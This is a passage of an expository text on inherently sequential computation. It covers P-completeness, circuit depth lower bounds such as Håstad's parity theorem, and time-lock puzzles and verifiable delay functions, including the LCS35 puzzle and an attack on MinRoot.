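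Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out methods that use a feasible number of workers and take time bounded by a power of log *n*. Much slower methods can still be very useful. In 1986, Jeffrey Vitter and Roger Simons described methods that take time proportional to √*n* for several P-complete problems, including circuit evaluation and unification, when the inputs are dense. A dense circuit has many wires per gate. A thousand gates can have almost 500,000 wires between them. Even if the gates must be evaluated one at a time, the workers can read all the wires into a gate at once, so they need about 1,000 rounds, times a small factor, while a single worker would have to follow 500,000 wires.

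In 1994, Anne Condon published a theory of strict P-completeness to identify when such a speed-up is the best one can expect. A problem is strictly P-complete if improving on its known parallel methods by a factor that grows as any fixed positive power of *n* would also speed up every problem in P.

Condon's main example is a circuit with as many layers as gates per layer. A circuit of *n* = 1,000,000 gates has 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, so 1,000 workers can evaluate it in √*n* = 1,000 rounds. She showed that a circuit of this shape with about *t* layers can reproduce any *t*-step run of an ordinary one-worker computer, ignoring factors of log *t*. If someone found a way to evaluate these circuits in time *n*^0.4 with a feasible number of workers, the million-gate circuit would take about 250 rounds, and so would the 1,000-step program it reproduces. Every program that runs in polynomial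 time would speed up correspondingly.

A large speed-up on a P-complete problem may therefore not carry over to other problems. The 1,000 workers evaluate the circuit 1,000 times as fast as one worker, but they need as many rounds as the original program needed steps, because the conversion into a circuit created most of the work they share.

The only other strictly P-complete problem Greenlaw and colleagues knew of was planning in Markov decision processes with a time limit, when there are about as many time steps as states. The obvious method starts at the last time step, works out the best decision for every state, and moves back one step at a time. With 1,000 states and 1,000 time steps, each decision has about a billion transition probabilities, and the method needs about 1,000 rounds, again ignoring logarithmic factors. No method with a feasible number of workers can be much faster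 unless every problem in P has a similar speed-up.

### Hard inputs and ordinary ones

A P-completeness proof concerns the worst inputs of each size. Rule sets that encode a tall circuit are hard to speed up, but a set of a million rules in which no derivation has more than ten steps needs at most ten rounds, each applying every rule that fits at once. To find out which kind a real set of rules, such as tax law, is closer to, one has to measure the length of its derivations.

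Some P-complete problems are also difficult because of how they are stated. Suppose some pairs of tasks conflict, and the aim is to choose a set without conflicts such that adding any other task would create one. This is called a maximal independent set. It need not be the largest possible set, which is much harder to find. A simple greedy procedure numbers the tasks and goes through them in order, choosing each one unless it conflicts with a task already chosen.

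Stephen Cook proved in 1985 that deciding whether the greedy procedure chooses a given task is P-complete. A later version of the proof, by Richard Anderson, uses NOR gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 0. The greedy procedure follows the same rule, since it chooses a task only if it has chosen none of the earlier tasks that conflict with it. The proof therefore turns each gate and each input into a task and each wire into a conflict, and numbers the tasks in order of evaluation. An extra task, placed first, conflicts with every input that is 0, so the procedure doesn't choose those inputs. It then chooses a gate's task exactly when the gate outputs 1.

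If any maximal set will do, the problem is easy to speed up. In 1986, Michael Luby published a particularly simple method. In each round, every remaining task gets a random number and joins the set if its number is lower than those of all the remaining tasks it conflicts with. The chosen tasks and those they conflict with are then removed, and the next round begins. The expected number of rounds grows only as log *n*.

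Even the greedy procedure is usually shallow. Guy Blelloch, Jeremy Fineman and Julian Shun proved in 2012 that if the tasks are in random order, the longest chain of decisions that wait for one another is very likely to be at most proportional to (log *n*)², whatever the conflicts. Suppose a million tasks are in a row and each conflicts with the next. Each task waits only for neighbours with lower numbers, so numbering the tasks from left to right makes a chain of a million. With random numbers, a chain is a stretch of the row where the numbers keep rising or keep falling, and fewer than one random order in 200 contains such a stretch of 12 tasks.

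This does not contradict Cook's theorem. His proof needs an order that follows the wiring of a circuit, and in a random order the greedy procedure would no longer evaluate the circuit. The result averages over the order of the tasks, with the conflicts fixed, so it applies whenever someone is free to shuffle the tasks. It doesn't help when the order matters, for instance when earlier applicants have a right to be served first.

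Satoru Miyano showed that Cook's result extends to many other greedy procedures. The procedure could require the network of chosen items to have no closed loops, or to be planar, instead of requiring that no two items conflict. Computing the greedy result is P-complete for almost any property that a network keeps when some of its points are removed.

However, a procedure that goes through items in order can sometimes be made fast in parallel. To connect a set of towns by the cheapest network of roads, a greedy procedure considers the possible roads from cheapest to most expensive and builds each one that joins two towns not yet connected. Cook showed that this procedure has a fast parallel version. The greedy procedure builds the 500th road exactly when the 499 cheaper roads, including any it rejected, do not already connect that road's two ends. Separate groups of workers can check this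 for every road at the same time.

Packing items into bins also becomes easier when the question is looser. One well-known method takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room for it. It never uses many more than 11/9 of the minimum number of bins. Anderson, Ernst Mayr and Manfred Warmuth showed that reproducing this packing is P-complete, but they also found a fast parallel method that produces a different packing with the same guarantee. Similarly, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, has a version that reorders the equations to limit rounding errors. Determining the steps of that version is P-complete, but other methods solve the equations quickly in parallel.

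Because of such cases, Greenlaw and colleagues suggest calling the procedure, rather than the problem, inherently sequential when the question refers to the result of a particular procedure. In deduction, no other answer would be equally good, because a statement either follows from the rules or it doesn't.

### Approximate answers

Some approximations are as hard to compute as the exact answer. Greenlaw and colleagues prove this for the size of the set that the greedy procedure chooses. Suppose we want to know whether the procedure chooses task 700 from a list of 1,000. We add a million new tasks to the end of the list, each of which conflicts only with task 700. If the procedure chooses task 700, it rejects all the new tasks, and the set has at most 1,000 members. If it does not, it chooses all the new tasks, and the set has at least a million. Even a very rough estimate of the size is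 therefore enough to tell whether it chose task 700. Adding more tasks extends the argument to any estimate accurate to within a fixed power of the true size, so a fast parallel method for such estimates would show that NC equals P.

Other problems can be approximated quickly in parallel, but only up to a threshold. One such problem is to find the largest number *k* for which a network of people contains a group where everybody knows at least *k* others in the group. The obvious test for a given *k* is to remove everyone who knows fewer than *k* others, but each removal lowers the counts of those who remain and may force further removals, possibly in a long chain. Anderson and Mayr studied how closely a fast parallel method can estimate the largest *k*. Such a method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the true value below one half, but guaranteeing any fixed fraction above one half is P-complete.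 For linear programming, getting within any constant fraction of the best value is as hard as solving any problem in P, even given a solution that satisfies all the constraints.

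## What has been proved about depth

P-completeness proofs only compare problems with one another, so they would remain true even if NC equaled P. Theorists have proved some lower bounds on depth without relying on any conjecture. Nearly all of these apply to restricted kinds of circuits or machines, and the bounds for ordinary circuits are much weaker.

### Parity with few layers

The parity problem is to decide whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A tree of small gates solves it in depth proportional to log *n* by combining the bits in pairs. The AC0 circuits in the earlier table have gates with any number of inputs but only a constant number of layers, and they need a very large number of gates to compute parity.

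A two-layer circuit can compute the parity of *n* bits as an OR of ANDs. Each AND has to test every bit, because flipping an untested bit would change the parity without changing the AND's output. An AND that tests every bit accepts exactly one input, so the circuit needs a separate AND for each of the 2^(*n*−1) inputs with an odd number of 1s. For 16 bits, that makes 32,768 ANDs.

A third layer makes the circuit much smaller. The circuit can split the 16 bits into four groups of four, then compute the parity of the four group parities with an OR of eight ANDs. Each AND takes either the parity or its opposite from each group, and an AND of eight ORs can compute either one. An AND of ANDs is a larger AND, so the two middle layers merge. This leaves three layers with 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 gates. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) extends this construction to any depth *d* of at least 2, using at most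 *n* × 2^(*n*^(1/(*d*−1))) gates.

Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1981 that no polynomial number of gates is enough at constant depth, and Miklós Ajtai proved it independently. Andrew Yao then gave the first exponential bound. In 1986, Johan Håstad came close to the best possible one, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*. He proved that a parity circuit of depth *d* needs more than 2^(*c* × *n*^(1/(*d*−1))) gates, where *c* is (1/10)^(*d*/(*d*−1)). For a trillion bits, the bounds are:

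| Depth | Gates needed, at least | Gates needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^999,999,999,999 | about the same |
| 3 | 2^31,623 | 2^1,000,040 |
| 4 | 2^464 | 2^10,040 |
| 13 | no useful bound | 2^50, or about 10¹⁵ |

Håstad states his theorem only for *n* above an unspecified threshold, but the steps of his proof work for a trillion bits.

### Random restrictions

The proof sets most of the input bits to random values and leaves the rest free. This greatly simplifies a shallow circuit, because a single 1 makes an OR output 1 and a single 0 makes an AND output 0. But parity remains as hard as before for the number of free bits, because fixing the other bits leaves either the parity of the free bits or its opposite.

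Håstad's main lemma, now called the switching lemma, makes this precise. It applies to an AND of ORs in which each OR has at most *t* inputs. Each bit is left free with a small probability *p* and otherwise fixed to 0 or 1 at random. What remains can usually be rewritten as an OR of ANDs with fewer than *s* inputs each, and the probability that it can't is less than (5*pt*)^*s*. The lemma also holds with AND and OR exchanged.

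Suppose that a circuit with four layers and at most a trillion gates computed the parity of a trillion bits. The argument against it takes three rounds:

1. Leave one bit in 100 free. The lemma with *t* = 1 and *s* = 10 allows us to rewrite the bottom gates and merge them with the layer above. The circuit still has four layers, but its bottom gates have at most nine inputs.
2. Leave one in 1,000 of the remaining bits free. Rewriting the two bottom layers puts two layers of the same kind next to each other, and merging them leaves three layers.
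3. Repeat the second round, which leaves two layers.

Each gate's rewriting fails with probability less than one in ten trillion, so with a trillion gates the probability that any rewriting fails is below one in ten. Some choice of values therefore makes every rewriting succeed and leaves about 10,000 bits free. This gives a two-layer parity circuit whose bottom gates have at most nine inputs. As shown above, each of these gates would have to test every free bit, so the original circuit can't exist. Choosing the probabilities more carefully gives Håstad's much larger bounds.

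In *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check a version of this theorem with the same exponent 1/(*d*−1) but smaller constants. AI coding agents wrote most of the formal argument.

Håstad's bound also limits how fast parallel computers can compute parity. Larry Stockmeyer and Uzi Vishkin showed that circuits whose gates take any number of inputs can simulate a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors, if each processor uses only fairly simple instructions. On such a computer, parity therefore takes time proportional to at least log *n* / log log *n*. For a trillion bits, this ratio is only about 7.5.

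Random restrictions don't work if the circuit may also use gates that test whether a sum is divisible by 3, because fixing some of their inputs doesn't settle their output. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky instead approximated the whole circuit by a polynomial of low degree. Parity still needs exponentially many gates when these divisibility gates are allowed. The method works for gates that test divisibility by any one prime number, but not for gates that test divisibility by 6.

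### One more layer

Parity is hard at every constant depth. Some other problems are easy with a certain number of layers but very hard with one fewer. Suppose a company has 100 warehouses, each with 100 shelves, and each shelf has 100 places for goods. A three-layer circuit can check whether some warehouse has at least one item on every shelf with 10,101 gates: an OR for each shelf, an AND for each warehouse and one final OR.

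With two layers, an AND of ORs needs an OR for every way of picking one shelf from each warehouse, to check that the chosen shelves are not all empty. That is 100^100, or 10^200, ORs. An OR of ANDs is no better, because it needs an AND for every way of choosing a warehouse and one place on each of its shelves.

Sipser studied versions of this question with more alternations of "some" and "every", and proved that removing one layer makes the number of gates grow faster than any polynomial. Håstad showed that the growth is exponential. For every constant *d*, there are problems that circuits of depth *d* + 1 solve with a number of gates proportional to *n*, while circuits of depth *d* need a number exponential in a fixed power of *n*.

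Håstad noticed that a circuit that always gives the same answer is correct on most inputs to Sipser's problems, so the depth hierarchy might have held only because of rare inputs. Benjamin Rossman, Rocco Servedio and Li-Yang Tan ruled this out in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015). They modified the problems so that smaller and shallower circuits do little better than guessing.

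The hierarchy does not separate NC from P, because Håstad's theorem covers depths only up to about log *n* / (3 log log *n*), while NC allows depths up to any fixed power of log *n*.

### Circuits without negation

Researchers have proved much stronger bounds on depth for monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. The main tool is a game that Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson introduced around 1990.

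Ann has an input on which the circuit outputs 1, and Ben has one on which it outputs 0. They want to find a position where Ann's input has a 1 and Ben's has a 0, while exchanging as few bits as possible. They can do it by walking down the circuit from its output. At an OR gate, at least one of the two gates feeding it outputs 1 on Ann's input, and Ann tells Ben which. At an AND gate, at least one outputs 0 on Ben's input, and Ben tells Ann which. They exchange one bit per layer and end at such a position. Karchmer and Wigderson showed that the converse also holds, so the smallest number of bits that always suffices equals the smallest possible depth.

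In the problem of deciding whether a network of 1,000 places has a route from A to B, suppose Ann's network has a route and Ben's does not. Ben marks every place he can reach from A. Ann's route starts at a marked place and ends at an unmarked one, so one of its streets leads from a marked place to an unmarked one, and Ben's network can't contain that street. To find it, Ann names the middle place of the route, which takes 10 bits, and Ben replies with one bit to say whether it is marked. They repeat this on the half that must contain the street, and find it within 10 rounds, using at most 110 bits.

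This equals the depth of the circuit that squares a matrix ten times, which also uses only AND and OR gates. In *Monotone Circuits for Connectivity Require Super-Logarithmic Depth* (1990), Karchmer and Wigderson proved that no strategy for the game improves on this by more than a constant factor. Doubling is therefore essentially the best method for this problem among circuits without negation.

In 1999, Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved bounds for problems that need much deeper circuits, including one that is essentially deduction from rules with two conditions each. Monotone circuits of polynomial size can solve this problem, but their depth must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of *n*. This proves the monotone counterpart of the conjecture that NC is smaller than P. Raz and McKenzie also showed that monotone circuits of polynomial size can solve more problems each time the allowed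 depth is raised to a higher power of log *n*.

This is only weak evidence about ordinary circuits, because negation can greatly reduce the depth needed. Suppose some pairs of people in a group are willing to work together, and we want to know whether the whole group can be split into such pairs. Raz and Wigderson proved that monotone circuits for this problem need depth proportional to the number of people. But a randomized parallel method solves it quickly by putting random numbers into a matrix, one for each willing pair, and computing the determinant. Determinants involve subtraction, which monotone circuits cannot do.

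### Machines without bit operations

Ketan Mulmuley (1999), in *Lower Bounds in a Parallel Model without Bit Operations*, placed a different restriction on the processors, which can add, subtract, multiply and compare whole numbers but cannot read their individual binary digits. He proved that a polynomial number of such processors cannot find the maximum flow through a network in time bounded by a power of log *n*.

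If the capacities of the pipes in a network all depend linearly on one adjustable number, the graph of the maximum flow against that number is made of straight segments. Mulmuley used networks for which this graph has exponentially many segments, too many for a short computation on these processors to reproduce.

Unlike a monotone circuit, this model includes most known parallel methods for optimisation problems and can compute determinants, so the theorem is better evidence that maximum flow is hard to speed up. But the model leaves out methods that work on the digits of numbers, such as the fast way of computing carries.

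### Ordinary circuits

It is easy to prove that deep problems exist, even with no restriction on the circuits. There are 2^(2^*n*) yes-or-no questions about *n* bits, and far fewer circuits of moderate size. Claude Shannon used this in 1949 to show that almost all such questions need about 2^*n*/*n* gates. A circuit of depth *d* with two-input gates has fewer than 2^*d* gates, so almost all questions about 100 bits need a depth of at least about 93. Looking up the answer in a table of all possible answers takes a depth of about 107, which is close to the best possible for these questions.

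Shannon's argument does not identify any particular hard question, and almost all the questions it covers lie far outside P. For specific problems in P, the known lower bounds are very small. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the best established lower bound on the number of gates is about 3.1*n*, proved by Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang, and mentions a recent preprint that claims 3.5*n*. For 100 bits, 3.1*n* is 310 gates, while almost all questions need 10²⁸.

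The best lower bound on depth for a specific problem in P is about 3 log₂ *n*, for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. It comes from a bound on formulas. Copying every intermediate result that a circuit of depth *d* uses more than once turns the circuit into a formula with at most 2^*d* input symbols. Håstad proved in the 1990s that a certain problem in P needs formulas with about *n*³ input symbols, so 2^*d* must be at least about *n*³. For an input of a million bits, the bound is about 60 layers.

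No one has ruled out that every problem in P has circuits whose depth is a fixed multiple of log *n*, which would put all of P in NC1. Theorists have proved that NC is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems that one worker can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some problems in PSPACE, such as determining who wins certain two-player games, therefore have no fast parallel method with a feasible number of workers. But no one knows a polynomial-time method for those games either, so this does not help to separate NC from P.

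Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. Researchers use TC0 to describe what a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute in one run through its layers. TC0 circuits can use majority gates, which make parity easy to compute. If some of a majority gate's inputs are constants, it can test whether at least *j* of the bits are 1, for any *j*. The number of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd *j*, at least *j* bits are 1 but not at least *j* + 1. Computing the parity of *n* bits this way takes three layers and about 1.5*n* gates. For a trillion bits, that is about 1.5 trillion gates, while a three-layer circuit without majority gates needs at least 2^31,623.

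Proving that TC0 circuits cannot evaluate logical formulas would separate TC0 from NC1, because formula evaluation is complete for NC1. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that a fairly weak lower bound would be enough. If majority circuits of every constant depth needed at least *n*^1.01 gates to evaluate formulas of length *n*, they would need more than any polynomial number. When *n* is a million, *n*^1.01 is only about 1.15 million.

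### Recent progress and the obstacles to more

Another route starts from three-layer circuits. Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that any circuit of two-input gates with size proportional to *n* and depth proportional to log *n* has an equivalent three-layer circuit with about 2^(*n*/log log *n*) gates, ignoring a constant in the exponent. Proving that a specific problem needs many more gates than this in three layers would therefore show that no circuit of two-input gates with linear size and logarithmic depth solves it.

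For about forty years, nobody proved a lower bound for three-layer circuits that was much better than the 2^√*n* bound for parity. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently constructed a problem in P with a much better bound. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that Chukhin then improved this bound and extended it to every constant depth.

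For a trillion bits, again ignoring constants, the exponent at three layers has risen from 1 million to about 2.7 million. For Valiant's argument to work, it must exceed 190 billion. Even that would show only that some problem in P has no circuit with both logarithmic depth and size proportional to *n*, which is much weaker than showing that NC is smaller than P.

Håstad wrote in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits* (2012) that work on proving lower bounds had almost completely halted. Razborov and Steven Rudich had proposed an explanation in the 1990s. Most known proofs rely on a property that is common among random functions, easy to check from a function's full table of values, and absent from every function with small circuits. They called such proofs natural. The proof for parity is one of these, since a random function, like parity, stays complicated after a random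 restriction.

Cryptographers, however, believe that some small circuits compute functions that nobody can feasibly tell apart from random ones. A natural proof against these circuits would give a way to tell them apart, and so would break the cryptography. TC0 probably already contains such functions, so the methods that worked for AC0 are unlikely to work for TC0 or anything larger. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) establishes a barrier of this kind without any cryptographic assumptions.

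In the 1990s, Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson proposed a way to prove stronger lower bounds on depth. They considered applying one function to each row of a square table of bits, then a second function to the results. The obvious circuit for this has the sum of the two functions' depths, and they conjectured that no circuit is much shallower.

If the conjecture is true, nesting small functions produces a deep problem. With functions of 16 bits, four levels of nesting use 16⁴ = 65,536 bits. If each level adds about 16 layers, the total is about 64. One worker could still solve the problem quickly by looking up the function's values in a table supplied with the input. In general, the depth would grow as (log *n*)²/log log *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*. The conjecture would therefore imply that NC1 is smaller than P. It would not imply that NC is smaller than P, because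 NC allows a depth of (log *n*)².

### Reasons to believe that NC differs from P

No one can yet prove even these weaker statements, so the lack of a proof that NC is smaller than P is little evidence either way. Researchers who believe NC is smaller rely on other evidence, including the failure to find a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem. Greenlaw and colleagues add that such a method would amount to an interpreter that could run any program, in any programming language, in a highly parallel way. They consider this unlikely, because it is very hard to work out from a program's text what the program does. Optimising compilers rarely change which intermediate values a program computes, or even their order, and a fast parallel version would have to change both.

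With a feasible number of workers, the known general methods for speeding up computation give large gains only on machines that are tightly restricted in some way. This also suggests that some problems are inherently sequential. Theorists have proved that such a gap between sequential and parallel computation exists in the monotone and arithmetic models.

Greenlaw and colleagues also cite a result about memory. If NC equalled P, one worker could evaluate any circuit of *n* gates with memory bounded by a power of log *n*. The natural way to save memory is to discard intermediate values and recompute them when needed. Theorists model this as a game in which a pebble on a gate means the worker is storing that gate's value. The worker may place a pebble on a gate only when every gate feeding it has one. Wolfgang Paul, Robert Tarjan and James Celoni proved that some circuits need about *n*/log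 *n* pebbles, so this approach can't keep memory that small for every circuit.

The pebble game leaves out methods that store a combination of several values in one place. In 1995, Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no method that gained anything substantial from doing this. The Cook–Mertz method behind Williams's theorem does gain substantially, by adding new values to memory that already holds other data. The limit on pebbles is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 1995, although Williams's bound on memory still grows much faster than any power of the logarithm of the running time.

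## Functions built to resist parallel speed-up

Cryptographers sometimes need a task that takes a set time no matter how many machines work on it. For example, a bidder may want to seal a bid so that nobody can read it before the bidding closes. Nobody has proved that such a task exists, so cryptographers pick computations that seem to have no shortcut and study what a shortcut would require.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, began with a method that does not work. The sender encrypts a message with a short key, throws the key away and leaves the recipient to try every possible key. A computer that tests a million keys per second finds a 37-bit key in about 19 hours on average. A thousand such computers, dividing the keys among them, find it in just over a minute.

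### Repeated squaring

Their time-lock puzzle has the solver square a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number *N*. Starting from *x*, the result after *T* squarings is *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*, where "mod" stands for taking the remainder. With *N* = 253 and *x* = 2, ten squarings give:

| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
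| Result | 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 236 | 36 | 31 | 202 | 71 |

The third squaring gives 256, for example, which leaves 3.

This is the calculation from the first section without the step that adds 3. Any number of rounds now has a short description, since 500 squarings raise a number to the power 2^500. A short description was enough to give a shortcut for running totals and savings accounts, but it is not enough here. The best general method known for raising a number to a power takes about one squaring per binary digit of the exponent, and 2^500 has 501 binary digits, so it still takes about 500 squarings.

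To make a puzzle, the sender multiplies two large secret primes to get *N* and sets *T* to the number of squarings the solver's computer can do in the intended time. She adds the result of the *T* squarings to the message's encryption key, publishes the sum, and destroys the primes. The solver does the squarings, subtracts the result from the sum to get the key, and decrypts the message.

Processors can split the work within each squaring, but Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to shorten the chain of squarings, so one fast computer solves the puzzle sooner than any number of slow ones. They thought the method best suited to delays of under a month, since somebody has to keep a computer running the whole time. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle until five years after its release, it opens about fifteen years after release.

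### The trapdoor

The sender can skip the *T* squarings because she knows the factors of *N*. In the example, 253 is 11 × 23. By Euler's theorem, the powers of 2, taken mod 253, repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 multiplications, so only the remainder of the exponent after division by 220 matters.

Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Because 1,024 = 4 × 220 + 144, the sender needs only 2^144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, she multiplies the results of the seventh and fourth squarings, 36 and 9, to get 324, which is 71 modulo 253, as in the table.

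This saves very little work for ten squarings but almost all of it for a million. The sender finds, in about 25 steps of squaring and doubling, that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220. Since 56 is 32 + 16 + 8, the answer is 81 × 9 × 3 = 2,187, which leaves 163 when divided by *N*. With an *N* of 2,048 bits, she needs about 3,000 multiplications no matter how long the chain is.

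Anyone who learned the number 220 could also find the factors. The two primes sum to 253 − 220 + 1 = 34, and the only two numbers with sum 34 and product 253 are 11 and 23. Working out the repeat length is therefore as hard as factoring *N*, which is trivial for 253 but far beyond any known method on today's computers for a well-chosen 2,048-bit number. The puzzle assumes a feasible number of workers, because about 2^1,024 workers could each try dividing *N* by a different candidate, making the chain unnecessary.

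A small change in the formula can determine whether such knowledge helps. Suppose each round squares the number and subtracts 2. If the starting number is *y* + 1/*y*, the next is *y*² + 1/*y*², then *y*⁴ + 1/*y*⁴, so the whole chain amounts to raising *y* to a power, and knowing the factors of *N* again gives a shortcut. For squaring and adding 3, nobody knows a comparable formula, and the factors don't seem to help.

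### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999, Rivest set a puzzle to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He designed it to take 35 years to solve, and it required about 80 trillion squarings modulo a 2,048-bit *N*. The laboratory sealed a time capsule that it would open when somebody solved the puzzle.

In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose this number. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings per second. At that speed, the puzzle would take over 800 years. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. On these assumptions, a solver who always used the latest machine would do less than a tenth of the squarings in the first 13 years, so starting late would delay the solution only slightly.

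Two solutions arrived in 2019, about 15 years early. The times in the table come from Rivest's slides for the award ceremony, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), and the two solvers' speeds are calculated from those times.

| | Hardware | Time | Squarings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest's plan | The latest computer each year | 35 years | 3,000 in 1999 |
| Bernard Fabrot | Ordinary desktop processor | 3 years and 3 months | About 780,000 |
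| Cryptophage team | Chip configured for squaring | 2 months | About 15 million |

Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished on 15 April. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he took three and a half years using a standard software library for large numbers, while Cryptophage, a team led by Simon Peffers, ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Cryptophage finished on 10 May.

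Rivest's forecast implied that computers would be about 20 times faster by 2019, but Fabrot's machine did about 260 times as many squarings per second as Rivest had estimated for 1999. All of the gain came from doing each squaring faster. MIT CSAIL quotes Rivest as saying that the 80 trillion squarings remain "unbroken".

His next puzzle requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many, with a 3,072-bit *N*, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). At the Cryptophage team's speed, it would take about 150 years, even without accounting for the larger *N*. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) estimates at least 15 years, so the estimate again relies on much faster squaring.

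### Hash chains

Another way to build a long chain is to apply a hash function repeatedly. A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits that looks random. Hashing a text, then hashing the result, and so on a million times gives a chain of a million steps.

Theorists can prove that such a chain is serial if they treat the hash as a random function that workers can use only by requesting outputs. Until somebody requests the hash of value 499, value 500 could be any of the 2^256 strings of 256 bits, so a worker who wants to start from it early has to guess it. On a chain of a trillion steps, a team that makes 2^100 requests has less than one chance in 10³⁴ of finishing even one round early.

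Real hash functions are public circuits, not random tables, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. A worker could in principle find a pattern in the circuit and use it to compute value 1,000 directly from value 1. Nobody has found such a pattern for the standard hash functions. Proving that none exists would involve the same difficulties as proving other lower bounds for ordinary circuits.

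A hash chain has no trapdoor, but a sender can still prepare a puzzle faster than anyone can solve it. She picks a million random strings, hashes them all at once on many machines, and publishes each string combined with the hash of the one before. Nobody can uncover string 500 without first having string 499. Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan described such a puzzle in 2011 and proved that, with a random function, solving a puzzle cannot take more rounds than the total number of steps the sender spent making it. The trapdoor in repeated squaring removes this limit, since the sender can use 3,000 multiplications to make a puzzle that takes the solver 80 trillion.

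### Verifiable delay functions

A hash chain has to be computed in order, but it can be checked in parallel if whoever computed it also publishes intermediate values. Given every thousandth value of a million-step chain, a thousand workers can each recompute one stretch and finish in the time of 1,000 steps. Together they still do a million steps of work.

Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, defined a verifiable delay function as one that takes a set number of sequential steps to compute but has a unique output that anyone can check quickly. For a chain of *T* steps, the checking time may grow no faster than a power of log *T*. Time-lock puzzles don't meet this definition because each one needs a secret to set up and outsiders cannot check the answer.

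One use of these functions is drawing lots in public. If a thousand people each publish a number and the total decides the winner, the last person can try many numbers privately and publish one that makes her win. If the winner instead depends on the result of an hour of repeated squaring that starts from the total, she can't work out the effect of her number before the deadline.

In *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (2018), Wesolowski built such a function from repeated squaring. Suppose a prover claims that ten squarings of 2, mod 253, give 71:

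1. The checker picks a random prime, say 7, after the prover has announced the answer.
2. The prover divides the exponent 1,024 by 7, which gives 146 with remainder 2, and returns 2^146, which leaves 31.
3. The checker finds the remainder 2 separately, raises 31 to the 7th power, multiplies by 2² and gets 71.

The check works because 146 × 7 + 2 = 1,024. The checker needs only the remainder of 2^*T* after division by the prime, which the squaring-and-doubling method finds in about log *T* steps. With a random 256-bit prime, the check takes a few hundred multiplications, even for a chain of trillions of squarings. To pass the check with a wrong answer, a prover would have to take roots mod *N* that nobody knows how to take without the factors of *N*. The factors must therefore stay unknown to everyone, including whoever sets up the system.

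Hash chains alone cannot provide this combination. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan showed in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* that no verifiable delay function can be built from a random function alone. Quick checking requires some mathematical structure, which may also make shortcuts possible.

### What a shortcut would require

A broad class of shortcuts for repeated squaring would also yield a way to factor *N*. *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments* (Katz, Loss and Xu, 2020) considers solvers who may use any number of workers but must build every number by multiplying two earlier ones or inverting one. Each round at most doubles the largest exponent reached so far, so after *T* − 1 rounds no exponent exceeds 2^(*T*−1). A solver who has the right answer by then must have reached it through an exponent other than 2^*T*. The difference between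 the two exponents is a multiple of the repeat length, and any such multiple makes *N* easy to factor.

In the toy example, someone who computes 2^144 reaches 71 in eight rounds instead of ten. The difference between the two exponents, 1,024 − 144 = 880, is four times 220. A fast solver of this kind would therefore also be a fast way to factor *N*.

Rotem and Segev (2020), in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, proved a similar result for solvers who may also add but cannot see the digits of the numbers. The result holds even if solvers have a polynomial number of processors and do calculations in advance. Neither theorem covers solvers who use a number's digits to construct the answer, and such a solver defeated another candidate function.

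The Ethereum Foundation wanted a verifiable delay function to generate shared random numbers. It first planned to use repeated squaring, but auditors found an attack on the procedure for creating a modulus *N* whose factors nobody knows. *MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) then proposed a chain in which each round takes a fifth root modulo a prime of about 256 bits. Modulo 23, for example, the fifth root of 3 is 18, because 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. For the 256-bit prime, taking a root by the usual method requires more than 250 squarings, one after another, but checking it takes only three multiplications.

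The designers wanted no attacker to be more than twice as fast as an honest user. In 2023, cryptographers at a workshop found a way to split the work of computing each root among parallel processors. The method works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. For example, the fifth roots of 3 and 5 modulo 23 are 18 and 11, so the fifth root of 15 is 18 × 11 = 198, which is 14 modulo 23. Attackers can compute the roots of many small primes in advance. Given a new number, their processors share the search, multiplying it by different numbers whose roots they know until one of the products factors into small primes. They then combine the known roots to get the root of the new number.

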